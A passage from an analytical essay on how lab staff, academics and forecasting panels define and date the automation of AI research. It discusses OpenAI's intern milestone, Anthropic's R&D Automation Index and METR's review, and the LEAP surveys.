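The OpenAI study seems to point the other way, since 68% of its scientists had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. But three messages over the study period were enough for a scientist to be counted. According to the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, the scientist brought a specific question in about 35% of those messages and an idea to improve in 36%. The scientist asked ChatGPT to propose the research question in only 23%. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao told *Nature* it is still an open question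 how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

According to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*, the 251 scientists OpenAI surveyed said they finished research tasks almost twice as fast with ChatGPT. They estimated that without it, research coding would take nearly three times as long and coming up with ideas would take twice as long. About 45% said having to check or correct the answers limited ChatGPT's value.

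Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted these estimates, pointing out that people, especially AI enthusiasts, judge their own productivity badly. In METR's first trial, the programmers' tasks took about 1.5 times as long as they believed (1.19 / 0.80). If the scientists were equally wrong, a speed-up of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.3, and the threefold gain in coding to about two. The tools have improved greatly since then and scientists' work is different, so the true correction could be much smaller.

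Google's survey gives a lower figure, but it measures time saved over the whole week. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues report that more than 600 scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. The two surveys would be consistent if scientists used AI on tasks that used to take them about 15 hours a week, since doing those 1.9 times as fast saves about seven hours and leaves the other 25 hours unchanged.

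The scientists in Google's survey mostly spent the time they saved on more research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, a lot of time spent checking AI output, and a shift toward safer questions. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves from computational work to physical experiments and validation. AI research needs few physical experiments, so its backlog would more likely be a queue for compute. Researchers interviewed by Forethought already described such a queue.

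### How far an agent should move a forecast

Using an agent is evidence for early automation only if the experience would be less likely were automation far off. Suppose a professor thinks there's a 30% chance that AI will run the whole research cycle by 2032. She then watches an agent do a month of her coding in two days. She thinks she would have seen this by now with 95% probability if full automation were coming by 2032, and with 80% probability if it were coming later, because coding looked like the easier part in either case. By Bayes' rule, her forecast should rise from 30% to 34%:

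(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

A lab engineer starts with a 50% forecast that agents will do most of the implementation by 2028. The same two days are much stronger evidence on this question. If the engineer would expect to see them with 90% probability when the answer is yes and 10% when it is no, the forecast should rise to 90%.

These probabilities are invented, but they show how two people could have the same experience, reason correctly and disagree more than before. If a survey then asked both when "AI research" will be automated, the engineer's date would have moved a lot and the professor's hardly at all. As in the ten-week example, they would be reporting on different parts of the project.

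There is a good argument that the professor should revise her view further. If she predicted in 2024 that agents wouldn't be able to write her code by now, she underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and she may be making the same mistake about AI's ability to come up with research ideas. Two of Owen's eight interviewees were in roughly that position. Someone whose pessimism about coding rested on general doubts about language models should probably trust those doubts less.

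How strongly success at coding supports the claim that agents can automate research depends on whether that success carries over to judgment. The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that it may not carry over quickly. The agents handled the engineering better than most collaborators had expected, but their papers still failed, mainly because of poor judgment. The evaluation covered only two projects, but in those projects unexpectedly good engineering was a poor guide to the quality of the paper.

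In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing an abrupt improvement in what they could do. He was working independently at the time, so he didn't fit neatly with either the AI labs or the academic researchers. His change of mind was about programming, and his own research loop, released that March, still needed him to tell the agent where to look for ideas.

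To learn how good an agent is at ideation, a researcher would have to give it some of that work. Each month she could ask it to choose between five experiments she is considering, write down its choice before running all five, and compare its record with her own. After a year she would have run 60 experiments and have 12 choices to score. That is enough to notice if the agent almost always picks the best experiment, but not enough to detect a small difference between its judgment and hers. The test would also cover only how well the agent chooses among her ideas. Whether it could have come up with them is harder to test, and the time it saves her on coding doesn't show whether it could.

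## How Anthropic and OpenAI measure automated research

Labs can count what agents do across their whole staff, while a researcher who tests an agent on her own projects learns only about those projects. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", and Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its AI R&D work, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met a safety threshold tied to AI doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress. Each lab chose what to count, so these measures are good evidence of what lab staff mean by automated research.

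### OpenAI's intern and OpenAI's researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said its own measurements showed that it had built the intern-level assistant.

OpenAI defines an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. If a task is well defined, a person has already chosen the problem and decided what would count as an answer. Human direction lets that person correct the system along the way. In the project on document order, the researcher would have the hunch and choose the comparison, and the intern would train the models and report the losses.

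Over the six months before OpenAI's announcement, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition of an automated intern allows for this help, which human interns also need. OpenAI can therefore have an automated intern even if its researchers can't leave an agent alone with a typical day's work.

An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This could overstate the agents' success rate, especially since people expect AI to struggle most with research that has no clear test of success. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks had a clear outcome and 45 of those succeeded, the reported success rate would be 75%. If only 10 of the 40 unclear tasks went well, the true rate would be 55%.

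OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose from January to July across several groups of tasks, sorted by how long they would take a person. The most likely reason is that the agents improved, though researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. The rates could also understate the improvement, because people tend to give better agents harder tasks, and sorting tasks by length only roughly accounts for difficulty. OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its metrics, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck.

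The other evidence is mostly about how much researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agents may spend most of that time on failed attempts. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more compute by then, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

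OpenAI also sorted the text its coding agents produced into the six phases Epoch AI proposed. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. That share probably understates how much agents contribute to planning, since deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may take thousands of lines. Still, infrastructure engineering seems to be getting automated first. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's research systems. Several teams that hold office hours for stuck researchers have seen attendance fall, and one has ended them to work on other improvements.

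OpenAI's March 2028 target is an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Its description leaves out the earlier target's restriction to "well-defined" problems and its limit of a few days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes a system of many agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" that can work indefinitely and coherently. Such a system would have to plan a long project and keep it on course, and its agents would have to divide the work among themselves.

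People would still supervise the system, but OpenAI hasn't said how much supervision is too much. Careful observers could therefore disagree in March 2028 about whether the same system met OpenAI's target. The intern has a similar problem, but its definition includes a task length that outsiders could test.

### How Anthropic gets to 26%

Anthropic published its figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), along with data on how it monitors its agents and divides its compute. It calls the figure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

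1. Anthropic gathers internal records of its research and engineering work, including Slack messages and other documents.
2. It samples the work. In July 2026 it sampled 20% of activities each week, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* (2026), an Italian press report.
3. An agent based on Claude turns the sample into a catalog of tasks, about 15,000 in all.
4. Anthropic's models rate how far AI has automated each task on Epoch AI's scale, from AL0 to AL5.
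5. The headline figure is the share of work rated AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads".

At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, as Mint describes it, a system would identify a problem, determine what work it needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

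Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic did not give an AL5 rating to any of the work it measured.

A modest improvement in Claude could have raised the index from 1% to 26% in six months, because the index measures the share of work above a cutoff. The rise therefore doesn't show that Claude became 26 times better at research. If much of the work was already near the top of AL3 in February, a slightly better model could have moved a quarter of it past the cutoff. The index could also rise quickly for another year and then stall because the remaining tasks are far from the cutoff.

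Using Claude to rate Claude's work is a weakness. A consistent bias would distort the level of the index more than its growth, but a newer Claude may read the same Slack thread differently from an older one. People could check Claude's ratings by rating some of the tasks themselves without seeing its answers. They could estimate a 26% share to within about six percentage points from 200 randomly chosen tasks, enough to reveal a serious error.

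The mix of tasks also affects the share that agents lead. Suppose a lab has 100 tasks and agents lead none of them. If agents then take on 35 extra tasks that nobody had bothered to do, they lead 35 of 135, or 26%, without having taken over any of the original work. People may also move to new tasks that agents can't do. Anthropic compared its summer sample with the mix of tasks in January and found no increase in entirely new work done by people, but this check doesn't cover extra work done by agents.

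If Anthropic's work were divided like the ten-week project, 26% would be 2.6 weeks. That would fit within the seven weeks of implementation, so AI could reach this figure without doing any ideation. The collaboration figure is more surprising. More than 90% would be over nine weeks, so AI would be doing much of the analysis and at least a little of the ideation. The division of weeks is invented and Anthropic's real mix is surely different, but a professor who thinks AI has no part in choosing what to try is probably wrong about this lab.

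*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. But two data points fit many curves. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 90% in late November 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same points reaches it in February 2027. Both projections are for AL4, where a person still supervises. The share at AL5 has been zero throughout, so it shows no trend to extrapolate.

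### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Before Anthropic had an index, it relied mainly on its employees' opinions. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers, who said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, mostly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

Under its safety policy, Anthropic had to determine whether a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could not easily do so. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy no longer helped, because its models had reached the top of them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the conclusion therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

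Sixteen people is a small sample for such an important decision. Even if all 16 had answered no, the survey could not have ruled out that about one in six of the company's researchers would have said yes, since 16 random picks would miss a group that size about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the survey gave little evidence about overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the assumption that people can judge such things accurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace anyone.

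Entry-level researchers are also at the lowest level of a career progression that Anthropic described in June. New employees carry out tasks that others specify. With experience, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. A model could therefore replace an entry-level researcher without choosing a problem, and Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about goals, in engineering as well as research. A survey respondent at a university who estimates when the job of "AI researcher" will be automated may be thinking of all these levels.

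Other surveys asked staff how much AI helped them. The Next Web describes an internal poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that by autumn, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR's earlier trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

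Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, Anthropic's models would not necessarily improve 12 times as fast. In the earlier model of labor and compute, if labor became 12 times as productive and the speed of progress doubled, then 12^λ = 2, so λ, the weight on labor, is about 0.28. If staff overstate their gains and the real figure is 6, λ is about 0.39. Both values fall within the range implied by Forethought's interviews. AI could therefore have transformed researchers' work even if models are improving only twice as fast.

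### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains that it is met when AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Before then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic then gave METR 11 weeks of access to test that claim. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and compute, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

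METR estimates that progress in October 2026 was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. The firmest public number comes from an index of many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

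The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks measure. It could miss slower progress in judgment, which Anthropic itself describes as weak. METR was also told that most of the gain came from AI assisting people and little came from AI working alone.

Outsiders can't fully check these measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, and wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". METR's assessment gains some credibility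 because, according to thezvi, its team did not expect a substantial acceleration.

Academics and lab staff see different things more because of unreleased models than because of redactions. Anthropic's benchmark data included three internal models stronger than any the public has used. thezvi writes that, with only the released models, a person could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A professor who follows published results closely could reasonably have concluded this summer that progress was not accelerating.

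METR also questioned Anthropic's August position. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic changed its position within a week. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which the company says it has determined that it met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that the two statements don't conflict, because the assessment covers one model and the filing concerns Anthropic's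 future research.

A lab could double its pace, and so meet this threshold, while people still chose every problem and interpreted every result, provided it had enough compute for the extra experiments. In the ten-week project, agents that sped up only implementation, making it ten times faster, made the whole project 2.7 times faster.

OpenAI proposes a different measure of pace, which is how well a model predicts held-out text after pre-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki suggests that all developers report it. On OpenAI's main test set, the average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the newest models more than 45%. The measure needs no AI rater or list of tasks, but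 it can't show whether people or agents found the improvements. It also leaves out progress made after pre-training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because the progress in between came from later stages of training.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same weekend the company announced its intern, Pachocki, one of OpenAI's leaders, published a warning about the dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

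### Who directs the work and who judges it

| Milestone | Task length | Human role | Judge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern, declared reached in September 2026 | Up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time | Defines the task and directs the work | OpenAI | Usage data, and success rates from an AI classifier |
| OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028 | No stated limit | Supervises | OpenAI | None yet |
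| Anthropic's "leads" level (AL4), 26% of work in August 2026 | No stated length | Writes a high-level prompt and supervises | Anthropic's own models | Slack messages and other work records |
| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | A junior job | Senior staff choose the problems | Anthropic, after surveying staff | 16 responses for Opus 4.6 |
| Anthropic's doubling of progress, declared met in November 2026 | Two years of progress in one | Any | Anthropic, with a review by METR | Benchmarks, interviews and expectations about future models |

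None of these milestones requires an idea that a conference would accept. A change to a training script that lowers the loss for no known reason could count toward every row. The AI Impacts paper task resembles the labs' nearer milestones in letting a person supply the question, but the result has to satisfy reviewers who didn't build the system and have no stake in it. The labs have mostly judged their own success. The main exception is METR's review, in which METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the mid-July models might have crossed the threshold.

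People also set the priorities in both of OpenAI's milestones and at AL4. The AI chooses the problem only at AL5, and even there the test is whether the solution works when deployed, not whether anyone learns something new from it.

The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues shows how much the two standards can differ. Much of the engineering behind the two papers would probably meet OpenAI's standard for its intern, even though both papers were rejected.

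## Forecasting panels that share one definition

Each lab mostly judges itself by its own milestones, but the Forecasting Research Institute asks academics, company staff, economists and policy researchers identical questions. In its first three surveys, these groups gave much the same forecasts. But only about 20 of the 339 experts worked at leading AI companies, so the surveys are weak evidence of what staff at those companies expect.

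### Who sits on the panel

The institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to survey it about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

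The institute looked for computer scientists among highly cited AI researchers of different ages and researchers with top-rated papers at leading conferences. Seventy-six joined, of whom 41 are professors. It looked for industry staff among people who had contributed to frontier models or worked at well-funded AI companies. It then sorted panelists by current employer, so a well-known academic who has moved to a lab counts as industry. Twenty of the industry panelists work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

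Employees of the companies that train the largest models made up 18% of the people originally invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees' answers more weight, raising their share to 16%, and found that the headline results hardly changed. Weighting can't show whether the employees who declined would have given the same answers as those who took part.

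Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each one, nearly three times as long as AI Impacts estimated for its own survey. Panelists can also win prizes for accuracy, which the institute calculates with a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule sets a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For a panelist who believes an event is 30% likely, the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 60%.

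Each question comes with rules for settling the answer so that the institute can score the forecasters. The rules for some questions use outside data, such as a benchmark score, and the rules for others use a later vote of the panel. One of the questions that relied on a panel vote caused trouble.

### The AI R&D survey

The panel's fourth survey, in November and December 2025, was about AI R&D. The institute wanted to learn whether panelists expected AI that improves AI to cause an explosion in capabilities, but the forecasts it highlighted are only indirect evidence about that question. They cover a coding benchmark, hiring, company valuations and data centers. For example, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more.

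The forecast closest to a researcher's work concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests. According to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*, leading models solved none of the hard problems without outside tools when the benchmark came out in June 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early. The institute will settle the 2026 question at 33% or higher.

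The experts' forecast was far off, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a note below the institute's post. Their forecast for 2026 therefore amounted to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and the chance of at least one such score in ten independent attempts would be 39%. Since the question was about the best score by any model, panelists should have allowed for some luck. According to the same note, the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each and three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number of problems that AI had solved.

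In earlier work, the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. That wider record is harder to explain by luck. A professor who relies on the panel's dates should probably move them somewhat earlier. Contest problems are unusually easy to check, so it is hard to tell from them how much earlier.

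### Eight-hour tasks and AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon, this time defined as the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The table gives the median forecasts from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
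| Year in which the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth experts expected by December had happened by May.

The two expert forecasts imply very different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes only one and a quarter more doublings, yet the experts put that in 2030, which implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years. At the four-month doubling time that one of Field's lab scientists assumed, a model could get from Mythos Preview's score to 8 hours in under six months. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or, as in the AI Impacts surveys, people may answer differently when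 asked for a year instead of an amount.

Panelists also said when they expected a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

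The date assumes that AGI arrives at some point, so it is earlier than an unconditional forecast would be. Someone who held all the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The median year for a 75% chance, on the same assumption, was 2065, so this person's overall chance would not reach 50% until about 2058.

As with the AAAI question, a panelist could expect AI to take over AI research well before AGI. This definition widens the gap, because a lab's best internal model would not count until it went on sale, and a company might pay more than five times a researcher's salary for a system that improved its next model. The experts' dates for 8-hour software tasks and for AGI are 20 years apart, so their forecasts are compatible with almost any date in that period for automated AI research.

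### Guessing how other panelists will vote

The institute's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, was the closest the early surveys came to automated research. According to the original report, "the average expert thinks there is a 23% chance" of that scenario.

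The institute, however, had asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Their answers were therefore not the chances of each scenario occurring. The pseudonymous writer titotal describes the mistake of treating them as probabilities in the forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and credits another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, with catching it.

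The difference can be large. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average she expects 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35% of the panel, to choose "rapid", and 35% is her best answer under the institute's scoring rule. If a panelist with the same expectations about her colleagues answered 23%, she would believe that rapid progress was only about 5% likely.

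Nobody knows how many panelists worked this way. titotal thinks many simply gave their own probability of rapid progress, because the description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster has admitted doing so. The published 23% probably mixes several kinds of answer, so it can't be converted back into a probability.

The institute changed its report, which now says that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that without a vote there would be nothing to score. titotal accepts that reason but would also have asked for a plain probability, even though nobody could score it. The institute also pointed out that its main findings rest on many other questions, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't undermine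 them.

The correction doesn't address Bouchard's other objection, that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expected less progress than that still had to divide 100% among the three scenarios.

The AGI question also depends on a vote, because panelists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take years to agree would give a later date. The institute explains this definition in its post on the timelines survey, but the heading there gives 2050 as the year AGI will "occur".

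### A threefold acceleration

METR and the institute also ran a pilot study in 2025 on what would follow if AI could do AI research. The participants were ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI. METR reports that five of those eight had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research, and warns that the eight don't represent AI experts in general. It doesn't say whether any of them worked at an AI lab.

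The study measured progress in effective compute, which combines growth in computation with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much compute as an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew g-fold each year in those six years, it would have to grow at least g³-fold each year in the two-year period, so tenfold annual growth would have to become at least thousandfold.

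The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then answered again, assuming that AI had already outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement between the groups disappeared.

Both groups thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even in that case, which fits the doubts of Forethought's interviewees. The pilot's participants didn't expect physical compute to grow much faster, and they thought improvements made after pre-training were the most likely to accelerate.

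Results on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that take people about a day, hardly moved the forecasts. Many participants already expected AI to beat human scores on it by 2027, so seeing that happen couldn't change their minds much. If someone gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will beat RE-Bench, AI's success can raise their estimate to at most 0.08 / 0.9, or about 9%. Someone whose estimate rose from 8% to 18% on the condition that AI succeeded at the month-long projects must have given that success at most a 44% chance (0.08 / 0.18). The superforecasters seem to have raised their estimates because the result would have surprised them.

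Participants also doubted that RE-Bench tested the right skills. One thought developers would unintentionally train models on similar tasks, which would raise scores without improving research. Another cited Owen's interviews and said the benchmark left out novelty and open-ended planning.

Assuming a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. The same eight people had given it a 20.5% chance assuming only that AI could win on month-long projects. They evidently saw a big difference between AI that can do a project and AI that can do the job, as AI Impacts had.

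Forecasters interpreted even this careful definition of acceleration differently. According to METR, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. This may partly explain why the groups disagreed so much about the probability of extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of the world's energy use in a year. The experts' median for each of the four events was above 18%, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration.

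### Academics and company staff under one definition

The panel's first three surveys allow a comparison of academics with company staff. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs on 68 forecasts, and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%). With a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that the groups expect similar futures, and they question the popular belief that AI company employees are more optimistic about progress.

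That conclusion is reasonable for AI companies in general but much weaker for frontier labs, whose staff make up at most about a quarter of the industry group. Suppose the 20 panelists at leading companies forecast faster progress than a computer scientist in 75 of every 100 random pairings, while the other 56 industry panelists did not differ from the computer scientists. The industry group as a whole would then forecast faster progress in only 57 of every 100 pairings, and a test with 76 people on each side would detect that difference less than a third of the time. Comparing the 20 directly with the computer scientists would detect a difference more than nine times in ten. The institute has the data to make that comparison.

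The institute gives a single figure for all experts in its posts on the AI R&D and timelines surveys, so the 2030 median for 8-hour tasks can't be attributed to academics or industry experts alone.

Murphy and colleagues contrast the panel's forecasts with those of the heads of the labs. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel was far more cautious, but Murphy and colleagues admit that they can't compare the two directly, because Amodei was not answering the panel's questions. A chief executive's public prediction is also a poor guide to what a lab's engineers expect.

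Experts disagreed even when they answered the same questions. A quarter of them put the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Across all the questions where panelists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. The experts had the same definitions and background data, so much of the disagreement must come from their beliefs about AI.

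Different groups can also give very different dates for the same definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters who were mostly early in their careers, 73% of whom reported professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, using the same definition as AI Impacts. The published researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave 2040, even in the answer format that produced the earlier dates. The forecasters probably answered about a year later, after more progress, but that is unlikely to explain the whole ten-year gap. People who choose to forecast AI progress may expect more of it than people who write papers about AI.

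## How much of the timing gap different work explains

Groups can give different dates even when they share a definition, and surveys so far don't report separate dates for lab staff and academics on the same AI research milestone. Estimating how much of the gap comes from the two groups having different work in mind requires starting with a date from each and changing one thing at a time.

### What the labs' 2028 means

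Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that there is about a 60% chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027. If the 30% means by the end of 2027, and the probability rises evenly during 2028, it passes 50% around the end of August 2028. That date is his implied median forecast, so it can be compared with the dates in the AI Impacts survey.

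OpenAI's March 2028 target is harder to compare because a company's target may be a date it expects to meet or an ambitious one meant to focus its staff. On Clark's odds, his own, more demanding event has about a 38% chance of happening by the end of March 2028. In 2023 the surveyed authors gave HLMI, which includes all of AI research, a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If OpenAI's target had a 10% chance of success, there would be no gap between it and the survey. OpenAI presumably thinks its chances are much better, but the target doesn't show how much better.

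One of Clark's descriptions of the event is that "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". A model might meet this description by rerunning its own training recipe with more compute, without doing any new research. He also writes of AI research being automated from end to end, which is closer to the survey's question about AI researchers as an occupation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he called the event "more likely than not" by the end of 2028.

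### Changing one thing at a time

The 2023 survey's date for automating the occupation "AI researcher" is between 2050 and 2116, so the gap between that date and 2028 is at least 22 years. The table shows how many years each change to the question removes from the gap.

| Change | Years removed |
|---|---|
| From the occupation to writing a paper on a given question | At least 8 |
| From writing a paper to replicating one | 7 |
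| From replicating a paper to fine-tuning a model | 7 |
| From both answer formats to fixed probabilities only | 7, for HLMI |
| From the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey | 1 on average for tasks, 13 for HLMI, about 22 for the occupation |

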